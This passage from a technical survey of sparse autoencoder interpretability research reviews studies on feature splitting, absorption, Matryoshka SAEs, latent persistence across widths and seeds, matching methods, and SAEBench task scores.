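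Leask and colleagues tested whether such decompositions make sense by having GPT-4o-mini describe the latents and meta-latents. They then gave it the descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent and asked it to pick that latent's description from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong options came from random latents. For example, knowing only that the answer involves science and Germany would usually be enough to pick out Einstein.

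The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions, so the listed parts don't add up to the whole latent. The other 45% might include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with the most similar directions from an ordinary SAE of comparable width and retrained the encoder, reconstruction was only slightly worse. This suggests that latents in a wide dictionary contain many of the directions that a narrow dictionary has as separate latents.

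So latents in a wide dictionary can often be divided, which means they fail one of the three requirements for canonical units. The language model itself may still have indivisible features. Suppose GPT-2 had a single Einstein feature and a separate scientist feature that was active whenever the Einstein feature was. An SAE trained to be sparse could activate one fewer latent by adding the scientist direction to its Einstein latent, and a meta-SAE would then find a scientist component in that latent. The way a meta-SAE divides the Einstein latent might also depend on the meta-SAE's own width and L0.

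### Feature splitting

A wider dictionary sometimes replaces a general latent from a narrower one with several more specific latents, which researchers call feature splitting. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports a latent that fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A wider dictionary had three latents in its place: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

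In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that a single Gemma Scope dictionary (layer 0, 16k latents, L0 of 105) has separate latents for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and tokens that start with a capital "L". To detect such splits, they ran sparse probing with the best latent for a letter, then the best two, and so on. A large jump in F1 when a latent is added suggests that the concept is split across latents. For the letter L, F1 jumped when they added the second latent.

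Chanin and colleagues point out that this kind of split does little harm, because both latents are easy to recognise and some users may even prefer two. Splitting is more misleading when a user searches for the general concept and finds only special cases. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. Each of the three directions still includes a punctuation component, but someone reading a list of latents would see no entry for punctuation and might conclude that the model has no such concept.

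### Feature absorption

Absorption leaves the general latent in the dictionary, but the latent fails to fire on some tokens it should detect. In the Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 with 16k latents and an L0 of 59, Chanin and colleagues found that latent 6510 detects tokens that start with S reasonably well, with an F1 of 0.81, but doesn't fire on "short". Latent 1085 fires on "short" and its variants.

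To test whether the model itself fails to connect "short" with S, Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma a spelling task with a few words and their first letters, followed by a new word. They switched off latents one at a time and measured how much the correct letter's score fell relative to the average score of the other letters. On "short", latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. They then removed from latent 1085 the "starts with S" direction that a linear classifier had learned from the model's activations. After that, switching the latent off had no significant effect.

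Latent 1085 is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 is, but it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually fires, so it contributes about the same amount of that direction. The model uses the fact that "short" starts with S, but someone who studied only the "starts with S" latent would miss this. Latent 1085 also looks like a detector for one word, so its description would give little hint that it carries spelling information.

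Chanin and colleagues reproduced the problem in a toy model with four perpendicular features. Feature 0 was present on 25% of inputs and each of the others on 5%. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. They then changed the data so that feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 contained both directions.

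Training favours absorption because both solutions can reconstruct the data perfectly, but absorption needs only one latent instead of two when both features are present. This lowers L0 from 0.40 to 0.35. The L1 penalty also falls, because with directions of length one, two separate latents have a total value of 2 on these inputs, while a single latent along the diagonal has a value of √2, or about 1.41. Any positive weight on the penalty therefore favours absorption in this example, so a smaller λ wouldn't remove the incentive.

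Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of SAEs for absorption and found it in every one. These included all the Gemma Scope residual-stream SAEs with 16k and 65k latents for Gemma 2 2B, and others they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption was worse in wider and sparser dictionaries, and adjusting the settings reduced it without eliminating it.

L0 also affected what the first-letter latents detected. For each letter, the researchers took the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the linear classifier's direction. A higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision, as in *SynthSAEBench*. Two people using different dictionaries from the same sweep could therefore each find a "starts with S" latent that covers different words.

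Chanin and colleagues found that average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and about 50 to 100 in later layers, but no SAE matched the linear classifiers. These levels are far below the L0 of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later favoured for layer 12, but the two studies used SAEs with different training methods and widths, so the results don't directly conflict. Chanin and colleagues warn against inferring an optimal L0 from their plots, because the results vary by letter. If the best L0 varies by letter, a single default is unlikely to be best for every concept.

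Splitting and absorption are both reasons to be more cautious about concluding that a model doesn't represent a concept than that it does. A clear latent for a concept is some evidence that the model represents it. If the latent is missing, or doesn't activate on an obvious example, the information may just be in a more specific latent.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka SAEs to keep general latents intact as dictionaries grow. They choose a series of sizes $\mathcal{M}$, and for each size $m$ the first $m$ latents have to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. Leaving out a small term that revives dead latents, the loss is

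$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents.

In a dictionary of 300 latents for a small model trained on children's stories, one latent fired on words for girls and women, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. In an ordinary SAE, this gap does not worsen reconstruction, because the "Lily" latent can supply the missing direction. In a Matryoshka SAE with the general latent in the first group and the "Lily" latent in a later one, the first group would reconstruct "Lily" badly on its own, and training would penalise the gap. This protection should be weaker when both latents are in the same group, because the "Lily" latent is then always available to supply the direction the general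 one misses.

In a toy model with parent and child features, an ordinary SAE's parent latent stopped firing when a child was active, while the Matryoshka SAE's kept firing. In language models at an L0 of 40, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and less overlap between decoder directions, but slightly worse reconstruction. Choosing the dictionary with the lowest error at a fixed L0 would therefore favour an SAE with more absorption over the Matryoshka SAE.

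Matryoshka training partly avoids the choice of width, since one dictionary contains several smaller ones. The developer still has to choose the L0 and the group sizes, and the small inner groups are prone to feature hedging. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the method also does not guarantee that the same useful latents will reappear in another training run or at another sparsity level.

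### Directions that persist across widths

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that dictionaries of different widths share a stable core, which grows with width.

Peng and colleagues assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ features from a fixed set of $M$, with directions distinct enough that the active features can be identified from the sum. They also assume that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can describe every input exactly with fewer than $K$ active latents. To describe every input exactly, a dictionary with fewer than $M$ latents must use at least $2K$ of them on some inputs.

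They explain the idea with the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word is efficient until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". "Blue square" would have the same drawback in a world where blue things and square things often appear separately.

A second theorem covers dictionaries too narrow to hold all the features. If $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and the features are numbered from most to least common, a well-trained dictionary with $m$ latents and the right sparsity recovers every feature for which

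$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

The sum is the combined frequency of all features outside the top $m$, and $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$. As the dictionary gets wider, the sum shrinks and more features qualify. The theorem therefore implies that a dictionary's most common features should also appear in every wider one. But the guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of features covered grows only with the square root of the width. The theorem also doesn't predict what share of latents should reappear in practice.

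Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs at nine widths, from 512 to 131,072, on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. Embedding models turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. The researchers compared each dictionary with every wider one, each time finding the largest possible set of one-to-one matches between directions whose cosine similarity was at least 0.7. They call a direction persistent if it has a match in every comparison.

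The original SAEs used a larger $k$ at larger widths, with $k$ = 32 for the first two rows of the table below and $k$ = 64 for the third. For the last two columns, Peng and colleagues replaced only the narrower dictionary in each comparison with one that had $k$ = 128.

| Width | Wider dictionaries to match | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Gemini with $k$ = 128 | Nemotron with $k$ = 128 |
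|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 58.7% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 39.3% | 41.5% |

The paper's headline figure of about 70% comes from the 4,096 row. In the 32,768 row, fewer than half of the directions persist, even though each needs a match in only two other dictionaries.

Peng and colleagues also compared dictionaries of the same width but different sparsity. At a width of 4,096, 72% of the Gemini directions and 80% of the Nemotron directions still had a match when $k$ was raised from 32 to 128. At 32,768, only 50% and 56% matched after a smaller change, from 64 to 128. Changing only the random seed gave a match rate of 54.5% for Gemini, so the change in sparsity is probably not the main cause of that mismatch.

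Latents that fired often were much more likely to persist. At widths of 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent latent had about an 80% to 92% chance of being more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one. A claim about a common latent is therefore more likely to hold in a wider dictionary than a claim about a rare one.

These results are compatible with the 657 unmatched latents in GPT-2. Leask and colleagues counted latents in the wider dictionary that were missing from the narrower one, while Peng and colleagues counted latents in the narrower dictionary that survived in the wider ones. Even if all 768 latents in the narrower dictionary survived, a dictionary of 1,536 could still contain 768 that the narrower one lacks.

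A similarity of 0.7 is a fairly loose standard for calling two latents the same. Two directions can each have a similarity of 0.7 with a third and still be at right angles to each other. For example, a latent that mixes "blue" and "square" equally could match "blue" in one wider dictionary and "square" in another, and would count as persistent. Such mixtures probably don't explain most of the matches, because Peng and colleagues got similar results when they compared latents by when and how strongly they fire. When they required a correlation of at least 0.7, 59.7% of the Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron latents persisted at a width of 4,096.

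A persistent latent can still be affected by absorption. In the toy model of Chanin and colleagues, the affected latent kept the right direction but failed to fire in a fifth of the cases where it should have. Its correlation with the true feature would be about 0.87, so it would pass both tests.

Peng and colleagues also predict that general latents which disappear as a dictionary grows will come back when it grows further. They found an example in the Gemini dictionaries among latents for words that start with "a". For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the share of words on which the general "a" latent fires.

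| Width | $k$ | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle width, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" cover most of the words that the general latent misses. The largest dictionary has both the specific latents and an almost complete general one. A reader who compared only the first two rows might conclude that widening a dictionary destroys general latents.

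However, the last row also has four times as many active latents. When Peng and colleagues used $k$ = 128 for the narrower dictionaries too, the dip disappeared, and they suggest that splitting may come mainly from limiting active latents too tightly. This fits the argument in *Sparse but Wrong* that a low L0 distorts latents, but is harder to reconcile with the finding that no Gemma Scope setting eliminates absorption. The results may differ because TopK stops rewarding extra sparsity once $k$ is large enough for all the features present, whereas a sparsity penalty continues to reward it.

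The two studies also used different kinds of activations. Embedding models produce one vector for each text, while Gemma Scope's autoencoders are trained on a language model's activations at individual tokens. Peng and colleagues describe tests on the residual stream as a natural next step. Until someone runs those tests, it is uncertain how far these shares apply to the dictionaries most people load.

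### Neurons as an alternative

Some researchers have returned to studying a model's own neurons, which require no choice of width or L0. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Researchers still have to decide which activations are too weak to count, and Cammarata notes that the 90% figure depends on this decision. There can also be many neurons to follow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest to keep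 its predictions almost unchanged.

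## Retraining with a different random seed

An SAE starts training from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. In many setups the seed also determines the order of the training data. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce different dictionaries. A difference between two SAEs in a sweep is therefore evidence about width or sparsity only if it is larger than the difference produced by changing the seed alone.

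In one of Peng and colleagues' Gemini dictionaries, for example, changing the seed left almost as many latents without a match as changing the sparsity level did. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to types of SAE. If two types differ less than two SAEs of the same type trained with different seeds, researchers can't confidently attribute the difference to the type, and few published comparisons have checked this rigorously. Users of public releases usually can't check it either, although Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds for a few settings.

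### Matching the latents of two runs

Shuffling an SAE's latents doesn't change what the SAE computes, so latent 500 in one run has no particular relation to latent 500 in another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, therefore pair up the latents before comparing them, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. If one SAE's latents were a shuffled copy of the other's, every pair would have a similarity of 1.

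The matching algorithm gives every latent a partner, even when the dictionaries are unrelated, so researchers also need a similarity cut-off. Paulo and Belrose run the matching twice, once on the decoder directions (what each latent adds) and once on the encoder directions (what makes it fire). They count a latent as shared if both matchings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7, and they call the rest orphans.

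Some researchers skip the one-to-one pairing and match each latent to the most similar direction in the other dictionary, so two latents can share a partner. This rarely changes the result. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on decoder directions in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, and the two sets of matched latents overlapped by about 98%. Adding the encoder requirement can change the result far more, as some results below show.

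### How many latents reappear

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

They then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia model, making nine in total. About 35% of the latents in any one SAE still had no counterpart in the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the trend much better than one that falls to zero. Extra runs would therefore keep producing latents that were absent from all earlier runs.

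Many orphan latents look interpretable on inspection. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written description predicted its firing with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words. Shared latents had better descriptions on average, but a good description doesn't show that a latent would reappear with a different seed.

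Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between seeds fell as they increased the width or $k$ and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. This probably explains much of why Leask and colleagues found more overlap, with 94% of latents matched between dictionaries of equal width. Paulo and Belrose point out that the earlier high figures for GPT-2 came from ReLU SAEs with fewer latents.

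A researcher comparing two widths therefore needs a baseline from retraining with a different seed at each width. If the wider dictionary's latents recur less consistently across seeds, some of those with no close match in the narrower dictionary would also have no close match in another dictionary of the same width as their own.

### Unstable latents and shared subspaces

Counting matches treats every latent as equally important. Gerasimov and colleagues asked how much the missing ones matter, and trained 96 TopK SAEs to find out. These had 16,384 latents and $k$ = 64, and read the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each run used a billion tokens in the same order. For each latent in one run, they calculated the share of the other 95 runs in which it reappears:

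$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{r=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(r)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

Here $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, $d_j^{(r)}$ is decoder direction $j$ in run $r$, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. A latent is stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the runs. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

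This is much higher than 42%, but Gerasimov and colleagues studied a different model and a different site, used half as many latents, and didn't require the encoder directions to match. Even the higher figure gives little support to claims about lists of latents. If someone picks ten latents at random and each reappears independently, all ten will reappear in a given new run only about 6% of the time.

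Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the measurement for five types of SAE at the same width. One of them, HierarchicalTopK, is a single dictionary trained to work at several values of $k$.

| Type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
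| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The sparser ReLU SAE is the most reproducible in the table but has the worst reconstruction. JumpReLU, the type used in Gemma Scope, does comparatively well on both measures. At an explained variance of 0.902, it has about a third as many unstable latents as TopK. Within the TopK sweep, raising $k$ from 32 to 80 more than doubled the unstable share, which agrees with Paulo and Belrose's finding on $k$.

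Width had no consistent effect on stability. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the number of latents from 16,384 to 65,536, the unstable share fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia 160M. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the unstable share stayed below 3%, while the stable share fell from 56% to 48%. Small differences probably mean little, since the paper reports the stable share in its main GPT-2 setting as both 52% and 45%, perhaps from different numbers of runs.

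#### What the unstable latents contribute

In the main GPT-2 setting, unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. These rates and the shares in the table imply that, of the 64 latents active on a typical token, about 3 are unstable, about 38 are stable, and the rest are in between.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared the importance of stable and unstable latents by switching off randomly chosen latents of each kind. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, to compensate for unstable latents firing less often and more weakly. Even so, removing unstable latents barely changed the explained variance and only modestly affected GPT-2's predictions, while removing stable ones did much more harm.

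The descriptions of the two groups also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable group's descriptions and 32% of the stable group's. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy on a balanced set of 100. It is therefore riskier to base a claim on a latent for words that begin with "Tro" than on one for phrases like "so as to".

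These results are reassuring for anyone who uses a dictionary as a whole, for example to reconstruct activations, but less so for someone who studies a rare concept. A latent that fires on one token in 10,000 can be important on that token and have almost no effect on an average.

#### The same space with different axes

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable latents are different ways of dividing up the same region of activation space. The directions from the worked example show how this can happen. Suppose one run learns "blue" (1, 0, 0), "square" (0, 1, 0) and "large" (0, 0, 1), and another learns these three:

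- (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), which is "blue square"
- (−2/3, 1/3, 2/3)
- (1/3, −2/3, 2/3)

The directions within each set are at right angles to one another, and both sets span the same three dimensions. But no direction in one set has a similarity above 2/3 with any direction in the other, so the match rate at a cut-off of 0.7 is zero.

To look for this in GPT-2, the researchers measured how many dimensions each group of latents effectively occupied. With equal numbers of latents, the unstable group occupied 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions and the stable group about 80%. The main dimensions of the unstable group in one run also described the unstable groups in other runs well.

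Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial data in 32 dimensions with 100 features, of which 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Latents for the other 20 reappeared across seeds only about a quarter of the time, though the SAEs did recover the plane to some extent. So crowding many features into a few dimensions is enough to produce unstable latents, but the researchers acknowledge that it may not cause every unstable latent in a real model.

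The region in GPT-2 is also much less specific than a plane, since it covers roughly 450 to 500 dimensions. A random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of a typical direction, so an unstable latent's membership in the region does little to identify the concept it represents. The evidence supports the claim that a certain kind of information is somewhere in the region, but not the claim that one particular latent is the model's unit for it.

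Researchers can combine SAEs trained with different seeds into a more stable dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many seeds, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable latents. But some latents drifted towards less reproducible directions during this training, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction.

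### Training on more data

More training reduces instability up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their GPT-2 SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell quickly at first and then levelled off at about 8%, so going from the usual 1 billion tokens to 10 billion removed only a small part of the instability.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on smaller budgets of 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The table shows their results for Gemma 2 2B. "Same partner" means that the encoder and decoder matchings paired a latent with the same reference latent, and "strict match" also applies the usual cut-off of 0.7 to both matchings.

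| Tokens | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, strict match | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 17% of the BatchTopK latents had a strict match. A developer who stops training when reconstruction error levels off may therefore stop long before the latents stabilize.

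Ghosh and colleagues compared every run with a single reference, so the table doesn't measure disagreement between seeds. The runs may also have started from the same weights. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched latents have the same number in both dictionaries (2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other), which would be almost impossible with independent starting weights. If the runs did share starting weights, the match rates overstate how well a dictionary trained with a fresh seed would match the reference.

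The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each selected activation only once. With their constant batch size, these can't both be true for runs with different amounts of data. The runs with less data may have been shorter, which could explain the improvement.

### Penalising large weights

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried to make dictionaries more reproducible by adding a standard regularizer to the loss, a small penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. On layer 3 of Pythia 70M, this raised the share of live latents that passed the strict test across three seeds from under 2% to about 35%.

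The penalty also killed about 90% of the latents. At $k$ = 40, the ordinary SAE had 16,384 live latents and the penalised one had 1,699. The number of shared latents therefore rose much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary. They didn't train an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 latents, which would have been the obvious way to check.

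Their baseline of under 2% is far below the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found for another small Pythia model with a very similar test. The site, width and training recipe all differed, and any of these could explain the gap. In a preliminary experiment on handwritten digits, 48% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7% passed the strict test. A seed baseline from one paper can therefore be used in another only if the recipe and the matching rule are both the same.

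### Whether matched latents have the same effect

Two latents can point in similar directions and still activate on different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether matched latents from different seeds have similar effects on a model's output, using the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a latent's contribution at one layer, ran the rest of the model and recorded how the output changed, then repeated this with the latent's match from another seed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

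Li used three combinations of model, layer and width, each with five seeds and 2,560 matched pairs. A strong match in the table has encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7.

| Model and layer | Width | L0 | Strong matches | Pairs that passed | Share of strong matches that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 512 | 304 (12%) | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) | 79% |
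| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) | 89% |

No weak match passed in any of the three. When Li shuffled the matches among trained latents, no pair passed, so a pair is unlikely to pass the test by chance. But at layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 strong matches failed, and most researchers would have treated each of the 512 pairs as the same latent.

A formula in the paper helps to explain the failures. Let $c$ be the similarity of the two decoder directions, $\rho$ the similarity of the two latents' values across all tokens, and $r$ the overall strength of the second latent relative to the first. The squared difference between what they add at the layer, as a fraction of what the first one adds, is

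$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

For given $c$ and $\rho$, this difference is smallest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - (c\rho)^2$. If two latents fire identically but their directions have a similarity of exactly 0.7, the difference is at least 0.51. It can only fall to 0.25, the limit in Li's test, if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. The usual cut-off is therefore too loose for treating two latents as interchangeable. When Li fitted cut-offs to predict which pairs would pass, the best decoder cut-off was 0.96.

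Li also found that two dictionaries can cover the same subspace without either being able to reproduce the other's individual latents, which limits what anyone can conclude from shared subspaces. To test whether the second dictionary held the missing latents' information in another arrangement, Li fitted a weighted sum of all its latents to each latent in the first. Between 544 and 2,048 latents per setting had only weak matches, and the weighted sum gave a good match for at most 11 of them. These were ReLU SAEs on image models, so the result may be different for TopK SAEs on text.

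### Findings that don't depend on particular latents

Some conclusions hold even when the latents change. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) tuned the image classifier ResNet-18 to recognise ten categories, such as churches and golf balls, then trained ten SAEs on it. The runs differed in starting weights and data order, and each learned a distinct set of latents.

In each run, Flovik found the latent most strongly associated with churches and used its direction to weaken the classifier's final weights:

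$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\max\big(0,\ 1 - \alpha\,|c_j|\big)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight from activation entry $j$ to category $i$, $c_j$ is entry $j$ of the latent's direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. As $\alpha$ increased, accuracy on churches stayed steady and then dropped sharply. The curves from the ten runs were nearly identical, and the same categories were hardest to suppress in every run.

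The finding survives because it concerns a procedure, "find the main latent for this category and suppress it", which doesn't require the same latent to reappear after retraining. It is also a fairly easy case because the layer comes just before the final decision. The classifier has already separated the ten categories by then, so almost any reasonable decomposition should contain a direction for churches. There is much less reason to expect a finding about a subtle concept in the middle of a language model to survive a change of seed.

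All ten runs used the same sparsity coefficient, and Flovik cautions that this choice also affects the decomposition. Several latents fired for one category when the coefficient was too low, which made suppression harder, and some categories had no latent when it was too high. Ten seeds at either setting might have agreed with one another just as well.

### Errors that every run shares

Agreement between seeds is evidence only against errors that vary from run to run. Anything the runs share, including their starting weights, can make them agree. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) show how strong this effect can be in *Ablating Archetypes*, which examines archetypal SAEs. These SAEs tie each direction to examples from the data and have a reputation for stability. Every run also starts from the same cluster centres in the data, so Brzozowski and Chung started an ordinary TopK SAE from those centres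 without tying its directions to examples.

On DINOv2, the mismatch between runs was 0.433 with random starts, 0.068 with a shared start, and 0.243 with the full archetypal method, which adds a constraint to the shared start. On Pythia 160M, the mismatch was 0.200 with random starts, 0.112 with a shared start, and 0.170 with the full method. The shared start accounted for the stability, and the constraint reduced it.

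Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. A latent that appears at two sparsity levels of the same width may do so partly because both runs began with the same initial weights. A user who takes the agreement as independent confirmation would be too confident in the latent.

Changing the seed doesn't remove the effects of settings that all the runs share. In the simplest case of feature hedging, where an SAE has one latent for two correlated features, every successful run would learn the same mixture of the two. The match rate between seeds would be 100%, even though none of the latents would represent either feature on its own.

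A low L0 could have a similar effect on a larger scale. If it pushes latents towards particular mixtures in language models, as it did in the toy models of *Sparse but Wrong*, seeds should agree more at low L0 even when the latents are worse. The TopK results on GPT-2 fit this, with 62% of latents stable at $k$ = 32 and 50% at $k$ = 80. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a smaller $k$ leaves training with fewer options. Under either explanation, the higher agreement at $k$ = 32 is no reason to think that the latents there are closer to the model's features.

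When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that were stable across seeds collapsed, although many latents still received convincing descriptions. Stability therefore reflects something about the trained model, not just the SAE training method. But a latent that mixes two real features in fixed proportions would also depend on the trained model and pass this test. To detect such a mixture, researchers have to change the SAE's width or sparsity as well as the seed.

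## Probing, unlearning and other scored tasks across sweeps

Someone who uses an SAE to classify text or suppress a topic may not mind if the latents differ between dictionaries, as long as the results are about equally good. Researchers can check whether they are by scoring every dictionary in a sweep on tasks with known answers. The scores also show whether a default dictionary is a good choice for a particular task.

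### SAEBench

In *SAEBench* (2025), Karvonen, Rager and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia 160M. They covered seven types: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, Gated (which computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly) and p-annealing (which changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training). Each type came in three widths (4k, 16k and 65k latents) and six target L0s from 20 to 640. All the SAEs were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

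They scored the SAEs on eight tests. The table describes seven of them and gives the L0s that tended to do best on Gemma.

| Test | What it measures | Best L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model predicts text with the SAE in place | High |
| Automated interpretability | How well a written description of a latent predicts which passages activate it | Low |
| Sparse probing | How well a single latent predicts a labelled concept, such as a profession | Moderate |
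| Absorption | How much first-letter information sits outside the main latents for that letter | High |
| RAVEL | Whether changing some latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still expects Parisians to speak French | High, above 400 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few gender latents helps a classifier that learned to tell professors from nurses partly by gender | Moderate |
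| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one class damages only that class's classifier | High, above 400 |

The eighth test is unlearning, which suppresses latents that fire on text about dangerous biology but rarely on Wikipedia. A sparse autoencoder scores well if the model then gets worse at questions about dangerous biology but stays accurate on other subjects.

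Karvonen and colleagues conclude that no single L0 is best for every task and suggest 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise. The Gemma Scope default of about 100 is in the middle of this range, which makes it a sensible choice for someone with no particular task in mind. But someone who wants to edit one fact without changing related facts should probably try a much denser dictionary.

The best L0 also depends on the type of SAE. The highest scores for probing with a single latent came from ReLU SAEs with 65k latents and an L0 above 200, outside the suggested range.

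Increasing width from 4k to 65k latents also had mixed effects. Scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved. Absorption got worse for every SAE type, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. SCR scores fell for most types but generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs. Sparse probing scores stayed within a narrow range.

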